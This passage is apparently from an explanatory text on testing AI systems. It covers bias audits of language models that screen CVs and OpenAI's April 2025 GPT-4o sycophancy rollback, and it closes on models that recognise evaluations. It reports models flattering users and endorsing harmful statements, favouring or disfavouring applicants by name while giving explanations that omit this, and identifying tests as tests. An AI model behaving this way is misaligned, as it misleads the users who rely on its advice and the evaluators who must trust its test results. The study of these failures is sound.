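The FDA's rules on updates are further along. In August 2025 the agency issued final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer can describe in advance the changes it intends to make to a model, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Changes outside the plan may still need a new application.

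For example, the maker of a sepsis device might plan to retrain its model every year on recent records, and promise to release the new version only if it reaches a stated sensitivity on fresh test data. The maker could then respond to a change in patients, such as the one COVID-19 brought, without waiting for another review. But the FDA would be approving the procedure and the tests before the new model exists. If those tests use a poor definition of sepsis, or include predictions made after treatment has begun, every later version can pass them and still be of little use to doctors.

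Devices based on generative AI, which produces text or images, are at an earlier stage. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked how it should assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

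## Screening job applicants: paired tests and bias audits

An employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done, just as the bank never learns this about the loan applicants it turned away. In the Swedish screening trial, by contrast, a missed cancer counted as an error once doctors diagnosed it. A model trained on past hiring decisions also picks up the label bias in those decisions, as the admissions program at St George's did.

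Employers have begun to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to read CVs and choose which applicants a recruiter will see. Most people would agree that a model's score for a CV should stay the same if only the applicant's name changes, for example from Greg to Jamal, even though nobody can say whether 7 out of 10 is the right score for that CV.

### Metamorphic testing

Checking this kind of rule is called metamorphic testing. A tester states how a certain change to the input should affect the output, makes the change, runs the program on both the original and changed inputs, and counts the cases that break the rule.

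Zhang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the sine function, for which sin(x) = sin(π − x). If a program returns 0.8415 for x = 1 and 0.8391 for x = π − 1, at least one output is wrong, because the two should be equal. The tester can tell this without knowing the sine of 1. A rule can also limit the direction in which an output changes, such as the bank's requirement that an extra missed payment never lowers an applicant's estimated risk.

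Seca lists 21 such rules for machine learning. Many involve changing the training data and retraining the model. For example, adding a column with the same value in every record should not change the predictions. Some rules follow from the algorithm itself, so a violation means the program has a bug. Others only describe what users expect, so a violation means the system does not do what they want. The name rule is of the second kind, because nothing in the design of a language model guarantees that a name has no effect.

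A metamorphic rule is only a partial test oracle, since it can expose wrong outputs but cannot show that any output is right. For example, a program that gives every CV 7 out of 10 never breaks the name rule but is useless for choosing applicants.

### Counting the violations

Economists used paired tests on human employers long before anyone tried them on language models. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. Those with typically White names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. A later experiment by Patrick Kline and colleagues, with about 83,000 applications to large US companies, found a smaller gap in callback rates of about two percentage points.

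In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted that later experiment to 14 language models. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a typically White name and the other a typically Black one. Each model saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. They set the models to give their most probable answer, so that random word choice would not create differences.

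The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the applicant with the White name, and in 443 only the one with the Black name. The gap in acceptance rates is therefore

(953 − 443)/24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

To see whether chance could explain this, the researchers used McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs with matching answers. If names had no systematic effect, each of the other 1,396 pairs would be like a coin toss, equally likely to go either way. The test calculates

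(|953 − 443| − 1)²/(953 + 443) = 509²/1,396 ≈ 186.

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value of 186 practically rules it out. The four pairs for one advertisement are not fully independent, but allowing for that still gives a 95% range of 1.8 to 2.4 points.

The gap shows only how far the violations leaned one way, not how many there were. GPT-3.5-turbo broke the name rule in all 1,396 mismatched pairs, or 5.8% of the total. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, broke it in 3,643 pairs, or 15%, with a gap of 3 points. If a model's violations were evenly split, it would have no gap, but many applicants would still win or lose an interview because of their names.

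### From 2024 to current models

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) is the best-known early study of using language models to screen job applicants. Wilson and Caliskan tested three models that turn a text into a list of numbers. They used 554 CVs and 571 job advertisements in nine occupations, and added names associated with Black and White men and women to the CVs. For each advertisement, they selected the 10% of CVs whose numbers were most similar to the advertisement's.

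The models selected White names significantly more often in 85.1% of the tests, and Black names in 8.6%. They favored White men over Black men in every test that compared the two. But the White names were about 5.5 times as common in written text as the Black names, to match the make-up of the US population. When the researchers used equally common names, the result reversed, with Black names favored in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models were therefore responding partly to how familiar a name was. The 85.1% figure is also only the share of tests with a significant difference, and doesn't measure how large the differences were.

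Later studies have mostly tested models that answer in words, and few have found the same pattern. Gao and colleagues tested 13 models released since 2024. Nine significantly favored Black names, and four showed no clear difference. The table shows five of the models, with a plus sign where White or male applicants did better.

| Model | White minus Black (percentage points) | Male minus female (percentage points) |
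|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (could be chance) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (could be chance) | +0.11 (could be chance) |

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but the older generation consists of one model. They suggest the cause is a change in how developers train models once the initial phase of learning from text is over. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which found a slight preference for women and non-White applicants, offers the same explanation, but neither group tested it.

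The results for women are fairly consistent across countries. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that, in a Japanese setting, five models gave women slightly higher scores than men with the same CV, although one model's difference could have been due to chance. The results for race are less consistent. A test with about 361,000 invented CVs, which its researchers summarise in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, found that leading models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage.

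### Adding a realistic job

Most paired tests give the model a CV and a short instruction. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In every test, they also told the model not to discriminate.

With the short instruction, the gaps were close to zero. Adding details about Meta raised the gap between Black and White applicants to between 6 and 9 percentage points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 2 points to 11 in the smaller Mistral Small 24B. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black and female applicants. The researchers suspected that the wording about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the gap, but the gap stayed about the same when they removed that wording.

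Other changes to the instructions had hard-to-predict effects. The gap disappeared when the three larger models had to write out their reasoning before answering, then returned when the employer wanted only the top 10% of applicants. The written reasoning did not help find the bias. In one set of tests, changing the applicant's apparent race or gender altered Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 CVs, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

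An employer therefore can't rely on someone else's test of the same model. It needs to test the model with its own instructions and job descriptions, and repeat the test when it changes them. Karvonen and Marks's tests were still simpler than real hiring, since most had no detailed job description.

The researchers also tried to reduce the gaps by changing the model's internal activity. They found the pattern of activity that differed most between Black and White applicants, and another that differed most between men and women, and set each to its midpoint while the model ran. This brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every setting they tested. The method requires access to the model's internals, which an employer that rents a commercial model does not have.

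### How the question affects the answer

The newest models in these studies show very little name-based bias when the instructions are short. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model rated applicants, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four.

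The researchers planned 36 comparisons between White applicants and other groups. About two would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so the researchers applied a stricter standard, which no comparison met. In hiring, acceptance rates for Black and White applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points, and a gap much above half a point was unlikely. Black applicants were rated about 0.05 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5, which may be a real but tiny advantage.

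These results are consistent with those of Karvonen and Marks, because Vohra and Ravikiran used short instructions, which had produced almost no bias in the earlier models too. The study does not show how the 2026 models would behave with a real employer's instructions. The hiring tests also used only 12 CVs. To check their method, the researchers added artificial bias to some of the rankings. They could measure large added differences accurately, but not differences as small as those reported in earlier studies.

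Vohra and Ravikiran also found two problems with ranking applicants side by side. When four CVs were identical except for the names, the models ranked them all equal, but when asked what such a request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The models also gave equal ranks when the CVs differed only in a hobby, so the ties do not prove that they were hiding a preference. The second problem is that this kind of test does not show how the models rank applicants who differ. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore used CVs of varying quality and gave each group of names an equal share of the good ones. When asked about these requests, the models mentioned fairness only 2% of the time.

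The other problem was the order of the list. The applicant listed first gained about a tenth of a place, an effect at least as large as that of any name.

Order matters more if the model has to choose a winner. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) had nine downloadable models compare CVs that suggested different ethnic backgrounds. When the models could not declare a tie, they mostly picked whichever CV came first, and in one comparison, one group's selection rate was 0.39 times that of applicants with an Anglo background. That difference, which would look like severe discrimination, vanished when ties were allowed. Seven of the nine models then declared a tie at least 94% of the time.

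Allowing ties makes the test cleaner, but an employer with 200 applicants and ten interview slots has to break them. If the employer lets the model break ties, the order in which applications arrive could decide who gets an interview. A tester should therefore use the format the employer will use and run each comparison in both orders.

Results also depend on which decision the model makes. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found models that were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man with the same CV. But these models also recommended lower pay for women, in some cases about 89 cents for each dollar offered to a man. Auditors who tested only hiring decisions would conclude that the models favoured women.

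### What else a name reveals

A paired test is meant to change one thing, but a name carries several kinds of information. Parents' choices vary with income and education, so a name can suggest social class. Naming fashions change, so it can also suggest age. If a model gives Black applicants lower scores, the tester can't be sure whether race or class caused the difference. Using many names from each group helps only if the sets of names are similar in other respects. Wilson and Caliskan's sets differed in how common the names were until they matched them for frequency.

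Including a name can itself change a CV's score. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared CVs with names to the same CVs without them. Some models scored both men and women lower when a name was included, and others scored both higher, an effect that would not have shown up in a comparison of men with women.

The result of a paired test can depend on how the test signals identity. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) studied requests for advice on health, pay and legal rights, signalling the user's race by name, dialect, earlier conversation or an outright statement. Answers to Black and White users were almost the same on average when names signalled race, but often differed when dialect or an outright statement did. For one model's legal advice, the direction of the difference depended on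 the signal. A model that passes a test with names may therefore still treat people differently when race is signalled in another way.

Testers can make the CVs more realistic by changing several details together, but then it is harder to tell which detail caused the result. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, for men and women from six ethnic groups. The male and female versions differed in name, title and pronouns, and also in descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models estimated salaries 1% to 2.8% higher for men. When the researchers separated the two kinds of change, the name, title and pronouns explained between a third and three fifths of the gap where they had a measurable effect. The descriptive words explained the rest. The researchers chose these words, although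 real CVs may differ in this way.

Swapping can also produce unlikely applicants. If a CV mentions membership of a society for Black engineers, putting a typically White name at the top creates a combination that is rare in the model's training data. The model's response might then be due to that rarity.

### CVs without names

Employers can remove names from CVs, but other details can still indicate an applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a university's alumni network. They used Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, and Georgetown and Emory, which have mostly White students. The models they tested favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, although a university may also indicate prestige or location.

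Chen and Xiao measured how much information about an applicant's background remains in CVs without names. They wrote 620 versions that listed the same languages but differed in a section on community work and interests. Models identified the intended ethnic background 76% of the time overall. They were right every time when the clues were obvious, and 9% to 69% of the time, depending on the model, when the clues were faint.

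The researchers found almost no effect on the scores, which differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100 between minority and Anglo applicants. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, did find an effect in a similar test based on Singapore. They made 4,100 CVs without names and found that models favoured details associated with Chinese and White men. Listed languages alone were enough to reveal ethnicity, while hobbies and activities helped to reveal gender. An employer that deletes names therefore still has to test for bias, and a test that only swaps names would miss bias triggered by these other details.

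### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires a different kind of test, called a bias audit. The law applies to employers that use software to replace or substantially assist human decisions about hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must have examined the software within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the software.

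The auditor doesn't change any CVs, but calculates how often the tool selects people from each group, usually from records of real applicants. The groups are defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For each group,

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group.

If a tool selects 50% of men and 45% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a problem, because two groups may be equally likely to score above the median while nearly all the highest scores go to one of them. An employer that interviews only the top 5% would then interview very few people from the other group.

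Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. Many people apply the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 US federal guidelines that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, point out that the 0.8 threshold rests on legal tradition, and that there is no evidence it identifies unfairness better than 0.7 or 0.9 would.

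They recalculated some of the 2024 results in this form, for one of the three models and for White and Black men only. The average ratio was 0.76, but ratios for individual job advertisements ranged from 0.04 to 1. The ratio was below 0.8 in 55% of cases and below 0.67 in 21%, so using the lower threshold reduces the apparent frequency of discrimination by more than half.

### Equal rates and equal treatment

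An impact ratio does not account for which applicants are qualified. The table shows two imaginary tools, each used on 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. It assumes the tester knows which applicants can do the job.

| | Tool 1, group A | Tool 1, group B | Tool 2, group A | Tool 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 45 | 25 | 54 | 27 |
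| Unqualified applicants selected | 5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 45% | 54% | 27% |
| Impact ratio | | 0.90 | | 0.50 |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 90% | 50% | 90% | 90% |

Tool 1 has an impact ratio of 0.9, well above the four-fifths threshold, but it selects 90% of the qualified people in group A and only half of those in group B. It reaches that ratio by also selecting unqualified people from group B. Tool 2 has a ratio of 0.5, well below the threshold, although qualified applicants from either group have the same chance of being selected. The low ratio is still worth investigating. The employer may have advertised in places where few qualified people from group B would see the job, or its definition of "qualified" may itself be unfair.

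Paired tests can detect differences too small to violate the four-fifths rule. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 percentage points would violate the rule only if the model accepted fewer than 10.6% of White applicants, since 2.12 is a fifth of 10.6. At higher acceptance rates the model would pass, even though the paired test shows beyond reasonable doubt that names affected its decisions.

An impact ratio can reveal a problem that a paired test misses, because the ratio reflects everything in real applications, including universities, hobbies and gaps in employment. If a tool rejects people who took time off to care for children, swapping the names on applications won't change the results, but the selection rate for women may be low. An employer that wants to know whether its tool is fair needs both kinds of test, and some independent evidence of who can do the job.

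### Few audits and little enforcement

Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, note that few laws require audits of hiring software. New York's experience shows that the wording of such a law can matter a great deal. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit results from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

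The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software influences decisions enough to be covered. Outsiders can't see how the employer uses the software. Almost all the published impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have treated groups that evenly, but an employer with a poor result also has a reason to decide that the law does not apply to it.

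In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department relied on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software never reached the department. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about software if they haven't been told that it assessed them.

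### The Workday case

The most prominent lawsuit over hiring software began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, a US company whose software many large employers use to handle applications. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, says the software discriminated against him on all three grounds, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports his claim that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him.

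Workday does not hire people for its customers, so the court first had to decide whether anti-discrimination law could apply to it. In July 2024 the judge allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim.

Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that the judge refused to dismiss further claims in June 2026. Gao and colleagues describe them as class-action claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and older workers. Sunil (2026) reports in *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* that the claims also allege disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law. Workday argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. According to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias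 Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*, the judge called that position "odd" because it could leave the company subject to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries.

The ruling lets the claims proceed without deciding whether Workday's software discriminates. The published paired tests can't settle that either, because researchers ran them on general-purpose models using instructions they wrote themselves, not on Workday's product. A New York audit would cover only part of the dispute, since Local Law 144 does not require impact ratios for age or disability. The applicants' lawyers can ask the court to order Workday to hand over its records, which would let them calculate selection rates for older and younger applicants from real decisions.

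## Releasing a language model: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Researchers could score the hiring tests easily because most of the models produced a yes or no, a number or a ranking. A chatbot is harder to score because it writes whole paragraphs in reply to anything a user types, and most questions have many acceptable answers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT, after the update did well on nearly all of the company's checks. Two days after the update had reached everyone, it had become clear that the model agreed with people far too readily, and OpenAI withdrew the update.

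This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. The brief also notes that the updated model endorsed harmful statements. OpenAI published a short account on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and describes the training and the checks in detail. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in a note with the same title, said he had found the first account thin and compared the second to a good postmortem of a software outage.

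### How OpenAI trained the update

OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from a large body of text and trains it further on good answers written by people or other models. The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training program adjusts the model to make highly rated replies more likely. The signals cover such things as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave.

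The April update combined several changes, including newer data and better use of user feedback and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. One change was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented figures shows how that can happen. A user asks about a plan to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant, and the model produces two replies. Each reply's total reward is a weighted average of the main signal and user approval.

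| Reply | Main signal | User approval | Reward if approval counts for 10% | Reward if approval counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the risks | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Training makes the warning more likely when approval has a weight of 10%, and the praise more likely when the weight is 40%. The outcome switches at a weight of one third. A code reviewer would see only that the weight had changed.

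OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately, combines them, and evaluates the combined model before launch. Each of the April changes had looked beneficial by itself. Engineers who build conventional software also run integration tests, because parts that work separately can fail when combined. OpenAI tested the combined model, but none of its formal release tests measured sycophancy.

### The checks before release

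OpenAI describes four main types of check. In an A/B test, a company gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their votes, preferences and usage with those of users who still have the old version.

| Check | Result for the April update | What it could not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | Sycophancy, because no set tested for it |
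| Safety evaluations | No failure reported | Most harm to users with no bad intent, because the tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | How often the problem occurred |
| A/B test | Users seemed to like the new version | Whether the replies they liked were good for them |

The A/B test had the same weakness as the cost score for hospital patients. OpenAI had trained the model to win users' approval, then used approval to judge the result. Timing made this worse because users vote right after reading a reply, while the harm from a bad decision it encourages may take weeks to appear.

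Serious harm to a small group can also barely change an average. Suppose one user in 1,000 is in serious distress, and the update turns all of their votes from positive to negative. If everyone votes equally often, the overall approval rate falls by only 0.1 percentage points. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so one in 1,000 would be 500,000 people. The fall might be even smaller with a sycophantic model, because some of those people would vote for the reply that harmed them.

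The expert testers had the best chance of noticing the sycophancy, because they spent a lot of time talking to the model in sessions that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but had not explicitly made it part of the hands-on testing. Some testers worried more about a change in the model's tone and style.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because a few experts felt uneasy about it. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The experts had no figures to support their unease, but the formal results did not contradict them, because high scores in mathematics and coding are not evidence about a model's manner.

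### Release and withdrawal

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI's monitoring and user feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that its software adds to every conversation, and this removed much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

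Because OpenAI had no faulty line of code to correct, it gave the model written instructions to behave differently as a quick fix and restored the old parameters as a reliable one.

### A written rule without a test

Nobody can write a full specification for a chatbot, but OpenAI's Model Spec did explicitly discourage sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for that requirement. This omission had little to do with machine learning, because the traceability record that DO-178C requires for airborne software would have revealed it.

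A suitable test had also existed since 2023, when Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, a rival developer, published *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. In one of their tests, a paired test like those used for hiring, the tester asks a model to comment on an argument, adding in one version that the user likes it and in the other that the user dislikes it. All five assistants they tested changed their comments to suit the user. The researchers also analysed people's choices between pairs of replies and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Using thumbs-up votes as a reward therefore risks training a model to agree with its users.

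After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to:

- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement and the A/B test looks good
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- add, in some cases, an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model and comment on it before release
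- improve its fixed tests and A/B tests, and test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations

The new power to block a release addresses the April decision most directly, because the people who made that decision knew about the experts' doubts. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, which they couldn't do by voting, but people who sign up to test a chatbot may differ greatly from those who rely on it for personal advice. The sycophancy tests will help with that one problem, but OpenAI acknowledges that it can't predict every issue and that some will appear only in real use.

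### Grading free text

A vocabulary of only 1,000 common words allows 10⁶⁰ different twenty-word prompts, so testers can try only a tiny sample. They also need a test oracle to judge the replies. The most common solution is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into the phenomenon it is supposed to measure, the task and the metric. In the well-known benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the stored one.

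Exact matching takes little computation and gives the same result every time. It works for a sum but not for a letter of condolence, which has no single correct answer to match against. It can also reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, and the score then partly measures how well the model follows formatting instructions.

For open-ended replies, testers can ask people to choose the better of two answers or rate each against a list of criteria. This is slow and expensive, and the graders can make the same mistakes as users. Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one.

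Many testers now use another language model as the grader. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts on pairs of answers with those of human experts. Excluding ties, GPT-4's verdicts matched the experts' 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. But when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4's verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. Later models are much stronger, but testers still need to run each comparison in both orders, as in the hiring tests, and check a sample against human judgements. That check can miss a grader's bias toward flattery if the human judges share it. If developers trained the grader and the tested model on the same kind of approval, both may have this bias.

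### Red-teaming and staged release

In red-teaming, skilled people try to make a model misbehave, for example by disguising a request for help with a crime. They can find faults that a random sample of prompts would almost never reveal. Because they choose prompts likely to cause failures, their success rate doesn't show how often ordinary users will encounter one. OpenAI used red-teaming on its most advanced models and risky new products to look for known and new harms. A tester who plays an attacker is unlikely to discover that a model gives bad advice to a lonely, sincere user.

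Developers can also release a model in stages to more and more people, as Waymo did with its driverless taxis. If 10,000 conversations in a small first stage produce no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as three in 10,000, by the zero-failure bound. At that rate, 500 million users having one conversation each per week would have 150,000 harmful conversations weekly.

OpenAI has since released its major models more gradually. In June 2026, at the US government's request, it gave GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, risks and tests.) GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of organisations in September before it reached ChatGPT's paying users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). Such previews can reveal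 security problems, but they provide little evidence about how a model treats people who ask for personal advice, because the first users are organisations.

### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, where many benchmarks are also published. If the training data includes the test questions, a model can score well by reproducing memorized answers. This problem, called contamination, means the test set is no longer held out.

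One way to measure contamination is to test models on new questions of the same kind. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote about 1,200 school mathematics problems that matched GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised those problems.

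Developers still have to allow for the possibility that a model saw test material during training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because older flaws may have appeared in the training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test using flaws from the previous three months. Astra again did substantially better than Sol, so memorization is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Developers need to renew a test like this for each generation of models.

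### Wording and test software

Small changes in the wording of a question can alter a language model's answers. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues varied only the format of prompts, such as the spacing and punctuation between a question and its answer. The accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by as much as 76 percentage points between formats. That was the largest difference they found, and the model is now old and small, so the figure doesn't indicate how much current systems vary. It is still better to test several phrasings and report the spread of results.

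The software around a current model can substantially change its test results. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with software that OpenAI supplied and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software. OpenAI's software kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next, so the model could build on its earlier work. Both scores are valid, but a customer whose own software discards the reasoning should expect performance closer to the lower score.

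### Related questions and error bars

The standard error in the loan example was calculated as if the test cases were independent. Many benchmarks include several questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage will probably get several of them wrong. The test of the police software had the same problem because it used ten photographs of each volunteer.

Testers can correct for this with the clustered standard error. For each group of related questions, they add up the differences between the individual scores and the overall average, and square the total. They then add the squares for all the groups:

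SE (clustered) = (1/n) × √[Σ_c (Σ_(i in c) (sᵢ − s̄))²],

where n is the number of questions, sᵢ is 1 if answer i is right and 0 if it is wrong, s̄ is the average score, and c runs over the groups.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 passages with ten questions on each. A model answers every question correctly on 60 passages and half the questions correctly on the other 40, so its accuracy is 80%. The simple formula gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or 1.3 percentage points.

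On a passage with ten right answers, each score is 0.2 above the average, which makes a total of 2 and a square of 4. On a passage with five right and five wrong, the total is 5 × 0.2 − 5 × 0.8 = −3, and the square is 9. The clustered standard error is therefore

√(60 × 4 + 40 × 9)/1,000 = √600/1,000,

or 2.4 points, nearly twice as large. If another model scored 84% with similar clustering, the simple formula would make its lead look statistically significant and the clustered one would not. Since both models answer the same questions, the tester can make a sharper comparison by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and calculating the clustered error of the differences.

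Evan Miller of Anthropic recommended both methods in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). On some popular benchmarks, Miller found clustered standard errors more than three times as large as the simple ones.

### What 445 benchmarks measure

A benchmark can be uncontaminated, robust to wording and precise, and still not measure what its name suggests. Psychologists, who test things they can't observe directly, such as personality, use the term construct validity for how well a score supports claims about the thing the test is named after. The OpenAI safety evaluations that could block a release, for example, mostly measured resistance to misuse, which is only one part of safety.

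Bean and colleagues reviewed how researchers deal with construct validity. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences up to 2024 and narrowed them to 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark. A team of 29 experts answered 21 questions about each paper.

| Feature of the benchmark | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines what it is supposed to measure | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
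| Relies entirely on data that were easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Relies partly on such data | 27.0% |
| Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Uses a language model as a grader | 17.1% |
| Uses human ratings | 13.0% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Gives evidence of its construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |

Nearly all the papers had a weakness in at least one area. Even where they defined the phenomenon they meant to measure, 47.8% of the definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Taking questions from an existing exam can also distort a benchmark. In an exam that bans calculators, the examiners pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers.

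The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But the lack of error bars is too widespread to be explained by a few disputed readings. The review covers published research, not the private tests companies use to decide on a release.

One way to check a benchmark's validity is to compare it with other benchmarks. Two tests of reasoning should rank models similarly, and a test of reasoning should not just reproduce the ranking from a test of general knowledge. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this approach to 56 benchmarks.

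### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model responds to test prompts as it would to the same prompts in real use. Recent models increasingly produce text that identifies a situation as a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, October 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had told safety researchers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening.

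Conventional software can also behave differently under test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the excess pollution by measuring emissions on the road. People had written that deception into the program, whereas a language model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it.

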